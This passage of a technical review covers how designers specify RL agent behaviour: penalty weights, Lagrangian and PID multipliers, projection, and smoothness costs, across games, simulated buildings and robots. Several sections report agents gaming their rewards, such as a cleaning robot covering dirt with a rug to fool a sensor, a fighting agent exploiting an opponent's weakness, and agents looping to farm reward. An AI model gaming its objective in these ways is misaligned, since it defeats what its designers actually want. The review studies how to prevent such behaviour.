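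Designers can also base a reward on recordings of human players. In a racing game that Lin worked on with the company Ubitus, an agent rewarded for speed zigzagged along straight stretches and took wide turns. Lin and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for reaching situations that appeared in an expert's recorded laps, and rewarded it more for also taking the expert's action. This agent drove straight, and its average lap time improved from 37.4 to 35.5 seconds, close to a professional player's 35.4. The method removed the zigzag without anyone having to measure it, but it also copies the recorded players' faults. An agent trained on recordings of overly cautious players needed 52 seconds.

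### Searching for weights by trial and error

A game studio usually has several requirements for a character, and some have nothing to do with looking human. Ubisoft, the games company where Roy and colleagues did much of their work, describes an agent that crossed a complex map but jumped needlessly and kept swinging its view. Another agent, trained for the fighting game *For Honor*, learned to run away and ambush its opponent. The designer had not intended this behaviour, which exploited a weakness in the computer-controlled opponent.

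Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good penalty weights for such requirements. In the navigation task described earlier, an agent had to reach a goal, look at a marker on 90% of steps, and avoid lava and low energy on 99%. They tried seven weights for each rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent with each combination of weights for 3 million steps.

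| Rules | Training runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All obeyed the rule, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 obeyed both rules and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None obeyed all three rules and solved the task |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with navigation, so almost any weight works. Lava often lies in the agent's way, so avoiding it makes the task much harder. The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1.

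The search with three rules took about a billion training steps. A designer would probably search more cleverly, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge and other search strategies can help. The weights were also widely spaced, so a good combination may lie between those they tried. Every agent faced its full penalties from the start, although raising penalties gradually has made other agents less sensitive to the exact weights. The result is strong evidence against a coarse search over constant weights, but weaker evidence against penalties in general.

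### Rules written as frequencies

Roy and colleagues propose that designers state how often a behaviour may occur and let a Lagrangian method find the weights. Each side cost is 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. Its average over a batch of $N$ recent steps,

$$\tilde{J}_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(s_i, a_i),$$

is then the share of steps on which the agent behaves that way. Ubisoft gives the example of limiting jumping to 10% of steps, so that the character can still jump when it must. It calls such limits hard constraints, although they apply only on average.

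A sensible limit can be easier to choose for a frequency than for other side costs, because a frequency always lies between 0 and 1 and has an obvious meaning. Roy and colleagues cite a robotics study whose researchers had to train an unconstrained agent to find the normal range of costs before they could set a limit.

A designer can also easily turn a prohibition into a requirement without switching from a penalty to a bonus. To make the agent look at the marker on at least 90% of steps, the designer gives a penalty of 1 on each step when the agent is not looking at it and limits such steps to 10%.

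To keep the multipliers stable, Roy and colleagues gave each rule its own critic, so changing a multiplier does not change the values the critics are trained to predict. They also updated the multipliers only every 2,000 steps, using data from the latest 2,000 steps. In early tests, frequent updates based on older experience made the multipliers overshoot, because much of that experience came from policies the agent no longer used.

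### Keeping the multipliers bounded

As described earlier, Roy and colleagues keep the total of the multipliers and the task weight at 1. They give each rule $k$ an adjustable number $z_k$ and calculate its multiplier as

$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

The constant $a_0$ reserves a share for the task reward, but a rule can still become far more important than the task.

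To test these normalised multipliers, they gave an agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. Training remained stable with the normalised multipliers, whereas with ordinary ones the weight grew throughout the impossible phase, the critic's errors diverged and performance collapsed.

### Obeying every rule and failing the task

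The more rules the agent is breaking, the less weight normalisation leaves for the task. If $a_0$ is 0 and five unmet rules each have a $z$ of 3, each rule has a weight of about 0.2 and the task has 0.01. By the time the agent obeys the rules, it may have learned to do so in a way that doesn't help it complete the task.

Roy and colleagues then added a speed limit and a requirement to stay on the ground for at least 60% of steps, making five rules in all. The agent could solve the task while obeying any one of the rules. With all five, it obeyed the rules but never learned to reach the goal. Under the formal definition of the constrained problem, this policy is far from the best, since other policies obey the same rules and reach the goal. But to get to one of those policies, the agent would have had to pass through policies that break the rules.

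Roy and colleagues solved this with the success constraint, which requires the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. An agent that does nothing violates this constraint, and the constraint's multiplier rises until the agent starts pursuing the goal. With this addition, the agent learned to obey all five rules and complete the task.

However, an agent rarely reaches the goal early in training, so the success requirement alone gives it little guidance. In the final version, the weight on the ordinary task reward, which includes small rewards for progress, is at least as large as the multiplier for success. In the example, if success is a sixth unmet requirement with the same $z$, the weight on the task reward rises from less than 0.01 to about 0.17. The agent learned much faster with this version. These results are averages over five runs of 10 million steps each.

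The method also worked in a larger world with buildings, mountains, tunnels and pads that throw the agent into the air. There the agent had four rules and a required success rate of 80%, and training took up to 50 million steps.

The success requirement seems to matter at least as much as the automatic weights. Without it, the automatic weights produced an agent that obeyed the constraints but failed at its task, which can also happen with a fixed penalty. The search over fixed penalty weights included a reward for reaching the goal, but nothing increased that reward's weight when the agent kept failing.

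Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends constraints as the default way to specify behaviour, but lists two limitations. Training takes longer because the weights have to adapt, although Roy judges that designers save more time by not having to redesign the reward repeatedly. Some behaviours are also hard to define as either occurring or not occurring on a given step. For example, a program can easily detect whether a character is jumping, but not whether it is entertaining to play against.

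### Penalties and cut-offs for repetition

A designer can also forbid a behaviour outright. AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, sometimes peaked at 900 or even 1,500 actions per minute, while human players reach at most 600. Ho and colleagues recount that its developers capped the rate to make the comparison with people fair. This hard constraint needs no penalty weight or model of the game, because the program only has to count actions.

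Agents in two recent projects had a different problem: they repeated actions that achieved nothing. *PokeRL* (2026) describes an agent for the game Pokémon Red with several penalties for repetition. The agent loses a little reward when it has visited the same tile more than three times in an episode, and more after five visits. A second check detects patterns in the last 20 actions, such as pressing two buttons alternately. The agent earns a small bonus for breaking out of such a pattern. That bonus has to be smaller than the penalties for the preceding loop, or the agent could gain reward by starting loops and then leaving them, much as the bicycle agent gained reward by riding in circles.

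To evaluate these penalties, the project compared 1,000 episodes before and after introducing them. It counted an episode as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern check more than 20 times. This definition uses the same counters as the penalties, so it can't detect new kinds of aimless behaviour that the counters miss.

In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (2026), an agent plays a card game, and the episode ends and counts as a loss if the agent takes the same action 30 times outside combat, reaches 150 turns of combat or takes 300 actions in one turn. The agent then loses any reward it could still have earned, including 1 point for winning, far more than the 0.01 it earns for each floor it climbs. The rule still allows 29 useless repetitions, so it would not make a character look natural, but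 it prevents the agent from collecting reward in an endless loop.

### Penalising known exploits

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty for cheating rather than clumsiness. A cleaning robot moves on a 5 by 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. It earns reward when a simple sensor no longer detects dirt on a square. It can earn this by taking the dirt to the bin, but also by covering it with a rug or picking it up and never delivering it. When trained on the sensor's reward, the robot covered two patches and delivered none.

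Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the agent covered dirt and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. The paper calls this method constrained reinforcement learning, but the penalty weight was fixed, so it was an ordinary penalty. The paper also describes the final agent as free of both exploits, but it reports a total cost of 1 with no covering, so the agent was still carrying one patch when time ran out.

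The penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the agent's performance fell back towards the unpenalised agent's. Osei did not report results for an agent with demonstrations but no penalty, which would have separated the effect of the demonstrations from that of the penalty.

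Both agents were also trained and tested on a single layout, with the dirt, bin and starting point always in the same places. Osei had built the grid with exactly two ways to fool the sensor, and the penalty covered both. The designer of the *For Honor* character had no list of unwanted behaviours to penalise, and learned about the ambushes only by watching the trained agent play.

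## Direct comparisons of fixed penalties, adjusted penalties and limits

Osei's cleaning-robot experiment changed more than the penalties, so it can't isolate their effect. A direct comparison changes only how the requirement is expressed, for example as a penalty or a limit. Chen and colleagues made such a comparison in November 2026 for heating and cooling in simulated commercial buildings.

### One comfort requirement, several treatments

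The task comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition in which one controller must run buildings it has never encountered. Every five minutes the controller reads the temperatures and sets the airflow and heating for each zone of a building. The challenge scores it by

$$0.6\,c + 0.2\,e + 0.2\,g,$$

where $c$ is the loss of comfort, $e$ the energy cost and $g$ the carbon emissions. Lower scores are better. The comfort loss is zero while every occupied zone stays within its temperature band, and it grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 degrees. The score therefore treats comfort as a penalty with a fixed weight. Chen and colleagues asked whether a designer should do the same or treat comfort as a limit.

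They tested two kinds of controller. A planning controller uses a model of the building to predict the effect of each possible setting and picks the best one. A learned controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The planners differed only in how they treated comfort and ran with the same buildings and weather in a simulator without randomness, so any difference between their scores must come from the treatment of comfort. The learned controllers also shared a network design and training length, but chance in training can still make their scores differ.

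### Penalty weights against a hard limit

The planner with a hard limit picks the cheapest of the settings that should keep every zone within its band. The planner with a penalty considers all settings and adds a penalty of $w$ per degree of deviation. The table gives average scores in thousandths for 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates) and 48 other buildings. The comfort column already includes the factor of 0.6.

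| Treatment | Training: score | Training: comfort | Training: energy and carbon | Unseen: score | Unseen: comfort | Unseen: energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| $w$ = 100,000 | 8.50 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 11.06 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| $w$ = 10,000 | 8.48 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 11.49 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| $w$ = 3,000 | 9.14 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 52.97 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
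| $w$ = 1,000 | 142.2 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 630.9 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

On the training buildings, the two highest weights give almost the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. At a weight of 3,000, the planner saves 3% on energy and carbon but causes more than six times the comfort loss. At 1,000, it largely stops maintaining comfort.

These weights are in watts per degree, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.6 in the score. To convert them, Chen and colleagues looked at how much the planner saved by giving up comfort. Lowering the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 saved 0.22 on energy and carbon but raised the comfort column by 0.88, which is a comfort loss of 1.47 before the factor of 0.6. The shadow price is therefore about $0.22/1.47 = 0.15$, roughly a quarter of the weight that the challenge puts on comfort. The hard limit loses almost nothing because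 comfort is worth much more in the score than the energy and carbon saved by giving it up.

A penalty can be better than a hard limit when meeting the requirement is worth less than the resources it takes. The planners did not use the score, so Chen and colleagues could recalculate it for the same runs with less weight on comfort. At a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard limit was still as good as the best penalty. At 0.06, the planner with $w$ = 3,000 was 1.8% better than the hard limit. At 0.006, the planner with $w$ = 1,000 was 28% better, because it used little more than half as much energy and carbon, and discomfort barely affected the score.

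The estimate of 0.15 is an average over a large change in the weight. The same calculation for the step from 3,000 to 1,000 gives only about 0.015, so the planner gains much less there for the comfort it gives up. This may be partly because the planner looks only five minutes ahead. It weighs the full cost of heating a room against five minutes of comfort, although the room stays warm for longer. A planner that looked further ahead might keep the rooms comfortable at lower weights.

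### Whether a tuned weight works elsewhere

A designer who tuned the weight on the training buildings would choose 10,000, which scored 0.2% better than the hard limit. On the 48 unseen buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse, and the comfort loss nearly doubled. The score was more than 1% worse in only six buildings, so a few buildings account for most of the difference. Across climates, the score was 11.6% worse in Phoenix, 4.9% worse in Minneapolis and 3.8% worse in Fairbanks, but did not change in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore.

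A weight that is slightly too low in training can be far too low elsewhere. With a weight of 3,000, the planner scored 7.5% worse than the hard limit on the training buildings and 379% worse on the unseen ones. But on the competition's hidden buildings, the hard limit and the weight of 10,000 had almost identical scores, 0.01185 and 0.01184. A tuned weight may therefore transfer well to one set of buildings and badly to another, and the designer can't tell which from the training results.

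A penalty weight of 100,000 matched the hard limit everywhere. A very high weight is safe for a planner that calculates the best setting exactly, but the penalty is then effectively a hard limit. A learning agent given such a weight risks falling into the inaction trap.

### Learned controllers over the course of training

Chen and colleagues trained the learned controllers with proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. One controller used the challenge's score as its penalty, with the usual weight of 0.6 on comfort. Another multiplied the comfort term by a Lagrange multiplier, which started at 1 and rose while the weighted comfort loss exceeded 0.0003 per step. The third projected its chosen settings onto those that the model predicted would keep the zone comfortable. All three networks received the model's predictions as inputs,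 so the network used with projection had no extra information.

The table gives the average loss per step in thousandths on four held-out scenarios.

| Training steps | Fixed: total | Fixed: comfort | Multiplier: total | Multiplier: comfort | Projection: total | Projection: comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 | 21.9 | 93.2 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 0.14 |
| 150,000 | 68.8 | 11.3 | 67.1 | 8.7 | 54.0 | 0.12 |
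| 400,000 | 49.9 | 5.7 | 46.6 | 2.2 | 43.7 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 | 10.1 | 37.8 | 0.6 | 40.0 | 0.12 |
| 3 million | 47.1 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 1.6 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The first three rows average three runs per method, and the last two average two separate, longer runs. With so few runs, small differences mean little. At 400,000 steps, for example, the projection runs ranged from 33 to 52, a spread wider than the gap between the methods.

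Projection leads early because it keeps the rooms comfortable from the start, so the network can learn to save energy. The other two controllers first have to learn to keep the rooms comfortable. Up to 150,000 steps, about half of their improvement came from comfort.

After about 1.3 million steps, the projection controller got worse in both runs. Comfort stayed good, but energy use and emissions rose on the held-out scenarios and in training. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause, but they ruled out exploration because the policy became less random throughout. They suggest that the algorithm trains the network as if the building had received the setting the network proposed, when it had received the projected one.

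The multiplier method finished with the lowest total losses, 21 and 35 in its two runs, compared with 56 and 58 for projection. However, its final comfort loss on the held-out scenarios was about five times the threshold it was meant to stay below. In training, the comfort loss fell below the threshold only when the simulated building was almost empty, so the multiplier kept rising and reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other. In theory, it would settle at the shadow price of comfort, which the planner's results put at a multiplier of about 0.25. Instead, the method worked more like a penalty that keeps growing.

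The controller trained with the fixed penalty never learned to keep the rooms comfortable. The penalty weight was about four times the estimated shadow price, so in theory the best policy under the penalty is also the best one under the limit. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak. All zones of a building share one reward per step, so a single cold room hardly changes it. A growing multiplier increases the effect of each violation on the reward.

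The experiment included only one fixed weight, however. A fixed weight 20 or 50 times as high might have worked as well as the multiplier, or it might have stopped the network from learning to save energy. The results show that a weight can be high enough in theory and still too low for learning, but not that every fixed weight would fail.

None of the learned controllers was close to the best possible policy. On the hidden test buildings, after 1.2 million steps, they scored 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the multiplier (lower is better). The planner scored 0.0119, about a third of the multiplier's score. The comparison therefore measures how well each method helps a network learn, and the planner's results are better evidence about which policies are best.

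All these results come from one simulator. More runs would show how much luck affected the ranking, but not whether it holds for other problems. Heating suits projection unusually well, since a simple heat equation turns the temperature band into a small set of permitted settings. A room that gets too cold can also warm up again, whereas a robot that falls down the stairs may break. Simulated rooms may follow the heat equation more closely than real ones do. If so, a real building would leave its comfort band more often, even with a hard limit on the predicted temperature.

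### Torque limits on simulated robots

Earlier experiments on simulated robots also showed that one weight does not suit every task. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) wanted to make robots' motors last longer by keeping the average torque below 25%. They trained six simulated robots with either an adjusted multiplier or a fixed weight of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 or 100. The table leaves out the weights 0.00001 and 100.

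| Robot | No penalty: torque | No penalty: reward | Weight 0.1: torque | Weight 0.1: reward | Multiplier: torque | Multiplier: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 94 | 32.8% | 17 | 24.0% | 73 |
| Walker | 24.6% | 3,364 | 13.6% | 824 | 25.2% | 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 2,611 | 15.7% | 866 | 26.0% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 617 | 28.5% | 1,152 | 24.3% | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 2,990 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
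| Ant | 36.7% | 1,313 | 16.6% | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

A penalty weight of 0.1 worked well for the ant, but it removed all of the half-cheetah's reward and most of the swimmer's, without lowering the swimmer's torque. Tessler and colleagues explain that robots that earn more reward need higher weights. They also warn that a large constant weight can dominate early training.

With the multiplier, three of the six robots met the limit and the other three exceeded it by no more than two percentage points. The multiplier did badly on the walker, which met the limit without any penalty and earned more than five times as much reward that way. The comparison also puts fixed weights at a disadvantage, because the nonzero weights tested were at least a thousand times apart and a good one could easily lie between them, as in Roy and colleagues' coarse search in games.

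*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) shows that a badly chosen penalty weight can be worse than no penalty. In its experiments, agents had to collect data and then move to their final positions, with 30 runs per method. They needed an average of 18 steps with a multiplier, 28 with no penalty for failing to finish, and 106 with a large fixed penalty for failure.

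Some researchers now choose a fixed penalty weight by rule. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each environment, then picks the one with the fewest violations among those that do not clearly lower the return. The rule chose 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another. Designers who use it don't have to guess the weight, but they still have to repeat the search for each environment.

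### Multipliers that overshoot

An adjusted multiplier can oscillate, as described earlier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains this with control theory. The usual rule sets the multiplier by adding up past violations, which engineers call integral control. Suppose a robot exceeds its twitching limit by 6, 4, 2 and 0 in four successive rounds. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier is 0.06, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12. It is at its highest when the robot reaches the limit, so it keeps pushing the robot to be too cautious.

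Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines three terms:

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the current excess over the limit, $I_k$ is the running total of past excesses (never below zero) and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in the side cost. With $K_P = 0.02$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0$, the multiplier in the example is 0.18, 0.18, 0.16 and then 0.12. It now starts high and is already falling when the robot reaches the limit. A positive $K_D$ would also raise the multiplier whenever the side cost is rising, even before the robot breaks the limit.

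Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals among hazards. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most environments. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the $K_P$ term damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200.

A larger step size for the ordinary multiplier also removed the oscillations, but at 0.1 the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With the extra term and a step size of 0.001, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the reward stayed high. In all four tasks examined closely, the extra term reduced total violations during training at step sizes below 0.1. Each of these results is an average of four runs.

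Stooke and colleagues also dealt with one reason why settings do not transfer. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the right multiplier is 10 times as large and an unchanged controller takes longer to reach it. They therefore rescaled the side cost's part of each policy update to match the size of the reward's part. Training then went almost the same way whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. This corrects for differences in units, but it doesn't solve the problem that Chen and colleagues found, which is that comfort costs more to provide in Phoenix than in Denver.

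### Recent benchmarks

Two larger comparisons only partly support these results. In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared adjusted multipliers with a carefully chosen fixed weight on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. For each task, they trained ten agents at each of 25 weights between 0.1 and 10, for a total of 2,000 agents across all tasks. They then used the results to find the best fixed weight for a given limit.

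The best weight varied with both the task and the limit. The best fixed weight, the ordinary multiplier and the PID controller each performed best in some cases, and changing only the limit could change which one did. In the study's first version, which covered four navigation tasks, the ordinary multiplier matched the best fixed weight on two tasks and beat it on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to how differently training proceeds when the weight changes along the way.

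This is consistent with the heating experiment, where the multiplier beat a single fixed weight that nobody had tuned for learning. An adjusted multiplier mainly saves the designer from searching for a good fixed weight, which took 250 training runs per task in this benchmark. Results also varied widely between runs with identical settings, so a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual agents that break it. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

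Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five runs each. The table shows four of the tasks and three of the methods, including their own, which is a multiplier with a correction.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier: reward | Cost | PID controller: reward | Cost | Their method: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (running) | 607 | 22.6 | 1,579 | 21.4 | 1,692 | 7.1 |
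| Half-cheetah (running) | 1,841 | 24.6 | 2,798 | 24.2 | 2,008 | 15.5 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 21.8 | 22.0 | 6.4 | 25.1 | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 9.1 | 24.1 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 10.2 | 24.4 |

The PID controller did much better than the ordinary multiplier on these two running tasks and much worse on the navigation tasks. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, found that the controller improved results on navigation tasks of the same kind. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the controller and the multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. A likely reason for the disagreement is that the controller is sensitive to its settings. Spoor and colleagues concluded that it needs careful tuning, although they tested only one configuration. The method of Belouadah and colleagues got good results, but they chose the strength of its correction separately for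 running and navigation.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The paper shows that the ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this design and reports less oscillation, but again only in simulation.

None of these multipliers enforces a limit on individual episodes. In a driving task in *Saute RL*, 1% of training episodes had a side cost of at least 64 with the ordinary multiplier and at least 83 with the PID controller. The paper's method, which tracks how much of the allowance remains, kept the cost at zero in at least 99% of episodes.

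*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a multiplier with a hard override. Its agent decides how long a machine can run before it needs the next control signal, and longer intervals save communication. If a monitor predicts a violation, the override replaces the agent's choice, while the multiplier only penalises it. The override has no violations by construction, so the interval is the more informative measure. For a pendulum, the average interval was 0.385 seconds with the override and 0.304 seconds with the multiplier, whose violation rate was 8% at its best point in training and 43% at the end. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the intervals were 0.281 and 0.188 seconds, and the multiplier's violation rate rose from 35% to 59%.

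On a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the multiplier had almost no violations at its best point, but its intervals were half as long as the override's. By the end of training, many of its episodes ended early because the agent failed, and the average constraint did not count these failures.

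## Robots: smoothness costs and operating limits

The benchmarks in the previous section ran in simulation, where motors overheat only if the simulation models heat. On a real robot, jitter damages the hardware. Mysore and colleagues worked with quadrotor drones whose neural networks turn a pilot's commands into motor signals. Networks from an earlier project followed the commands reasonably well in the simulator, but on the drone their signals oscillated so fast that the motors overheated or the drone could not fly at all. The oscillation also drained the battery and shortened flights. Only a handful of the networks were fit to fly.

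The obvious remedy is to smooth the network's output with a filter. Filters are common in robotics, but Mysore and colleagues found that they worked inconsistently with neural networks. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn that the network's raw output may oscillate even more when a filter hides the effect. They add that a filter also depends on past commands, so a network given only the current observation can't predict what its next command will do. Most designers therefore try to make the policy itself smooth.

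### Costs on torque, power and change of action

The usual side costs use only quantities the controller already has. Let $a_t$ be the joint positions that the policy commands, $\tau_t$ the joint torques and $\dot q_t$ the joint speeds.

| Side cost | Formula | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|
| Torque | $\lVert\tau_t\rVert^2$ | Straining the motors, even when standing still |
| Power | $\sum_j \lvert\tau_{t,j}\,\dot q_{t,j}\rvert$ | Forceful, fast movement |
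| Change of action | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2$ | Any quick movement |
| Change of the change | $\lVert a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\rVert^2$ | Reversals and jerks |

The last two costs are easy to confuse. The cost on the change of action is 1 at every step whether a joint's commands run 0, 1, 2, 3 or 0, 1, 0, 1. The fourth cost is 0 for the steady movement and 4 per step for the zigzag, so it penalises only the twitching. Many reward functions include both costs.

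Published weights for these costs can be reused in another project only if the units match. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues divide each change by the time step before squaring it. At 100 commands per second, this makes the cost 10,000 times what the formula in the table gives.

### Smoothness in the training loss

Mysore and colleagues object to putting smoothness into the reward at all. A penalty in the reward reaches the policy only through the critic, which has to learn from noisy experience how much each command contributes to it. But smoothness depends only on the policy's own outputs, which the training program can compare directly. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), leaves the reward alone and changes the objective that the policy network is trained on:

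$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1})\rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar s_t)\rVert .$$

$J$ is the ordinary training objective. The first added term compares the actions for two consecutive states. The second compares the action for a state with the action for $\bar s_t$, a copy of that state with a little random noise added. This term discourages the network from reacting to sensor noise.

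Tests of CAPS covered four simulated tasks and four learning algorithms, with 11 agents trained for each combination. The measure of jitter was the average frequency of the control signal, with each frequency weighted by its strength. CAPS reduced jitter in all 16 combinations, in one case by 87%. On a pendulum task, three of the four algorithms earned less reward with CAPS because the agents took longer to swing the pendulum into place. On a four-legged walking task, all four earned more on average, but results varied so much between agents that the gains could be due to chance.

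On the real drone, the controller trained with CAPS used almost 80% less power than the earlier controller, which relied on a carefully tuned reward. The CAPS controller used a much simpler reward, which had not produced flyable controllers without the extra CAPS terms, so those terms probably account for most of the reduction.

CAPS is still a penalty with weights to choose, and it discourages movements that the task needs. It also works only for habits that a program can calculate from the network's outputs. The formula could not stop a character from spinning on the spot, because a steady turn needs no change of action.

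### Smoothness in the network

A third approach restricts the network so that a small change in its input can produce only a limited change in its output. Christmann and colleagues compared two loss-based methods, three network-based ones and two hybrids on eight simulated tasks, with nine training runs per method. L2C2, one of the loss-based methods, penalises differences between the network's outputs at a state and at a random point on the way to the next state, and does the same for the critic. It has no term for consecutive actions. The better hybrid combines L2C2 with LipsNet, a network that learns how sensitive it may be to each input.

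The table shows five of the tasks. Lower jitter is better.

| Task | Return: no smoothing | Return: CAPS | Return: best hybrid | Jitter: no smoothing | Jitter: CAPS | Jitter: best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a cube | 5,025 | 4,421 | 4,913 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 1.57 |
| Quadruped, imitating an animal's gait | 697 | 689 | 678 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Quadruped, following speed commands | 5.98 | 5.99 | 5.83 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
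| Quadruped, standing on its hind legs | 3.37 | 3.35 | 3.45 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Lunar lander | 170 | −117 | −281 | 6.24 | 2.20 | 0.95 |

Christmann and colleagues report that the best hybrid was 26.8% smoother than an ordinary network and performed at most 2.8% worse. These figures leave out the lunar lander and a walking task, where results varied widely between methods. The hybrid doubled the return in the walking task but failed completely in the lunar lander, where they suggest training got stuck on smoothness too early. The figures do include a simulated arm that reaches for targets. Its return was about 3.6% worse, which exceeds the 2.8% limit but is well within the variation between runs.

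Even with smoothness taken out of the reward, an agent can still be smooth because it does very little. The clearest case is a network-based method that rescales the last layer's weights. In the cube task, it cut jitter from 1.82 to 0.09, but the return fell from 5,025 to 166.

Christmann and colleagues also ran the three quadruped tasks on a real robot, in six-second recordings. The methods differed less than in simulation, partly because the team had randomised friction, mass and sensor noise during training, which made even the ordinary network smoother. On two of the tasks, several methods were jerkier than the ordinary network. L2C2 and the best hybrid did best overall. When someone lifted the robot or flipped it over, ordinary policies produced bursts of rapid oscillation, while with the hybrid the robot stopped moving until it was upright again.

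*Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that in the original CAPS experiments the comparison of consecutive actions affected smoothness more than the comparison with noisy copies. Mysore and colleagues had expected the noisy-copy comparison to matter mainly when a policy moves from simulation to a real machine. L2C2's success is consistent with that expectation, since it has only a comparison of this kind and was among the best methods on the real quadruped.

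The benchmark deliberately excluded reward penalties, so its results don't show whether a well-tuned penalty would have done as well. Penalties are still used, for example in the 2026 humanoid controller Athena-WBC, while Shamass's driving controller from the same year uses a second network for smoothing.

### Shaping a humanoid's run

Designers usually also add posture terms to a robot's reward to guide learning. Jeon and colleagues tested whether these terms work better in potential-based form, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward combined two terms for following commands with penalties for torque, changes of action, exceeding joint limits and falling. They then added three terms for keeping the torso upright, keeping it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keeping the legs straight and symmetrical.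 One version of these terms rewarded good posture at every step, and the other rewarded only improvements in posture. They ran training ten times with each version and ten times with the basic reward alone.

All three reached a similar level. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster, but its results varied about half as much between runs. The larger difference appeared when the researchers varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With ordinary shaping, high weights made the robot hold its posture even when that made it run worse. A high weight on an upright torso did the most harm, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based version was far less sensitive to these changes. Its robot also ran at an average height of 0.639 metres, while the ordinary version settled at 0.596, close to the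 stated target.

Part of this robustness has a simple explanation. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct formula, so they left the discount factor out of the shaping term and paid $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. The agent still discounted its return by $\gamma = 0.99$. Over an endless run, the shaping then adds up to

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t).$$

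The first part is the same for every policy, and the second is ordinary shaping at one hundredth of the weight. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds exactly, but even at ten times the weight, the best policy is biased only as much as it would be by ordinary shaping at a tenth of the original weight.

In the same study, the robot ran with its legs turned inward when trained with the basic reward alone, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. The habit probably helped the robot avoid falling early in training, but later it caused falls in fast turns. The result seems to contradict the claim that shaping can't remove a habit, but shaping helped the robot find a gait that was already better under the basic reward. The torque and action penalties, which are meant to change the best policy, stayed ordinary penalties in all three versions.

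### Three rewards and eleven limits

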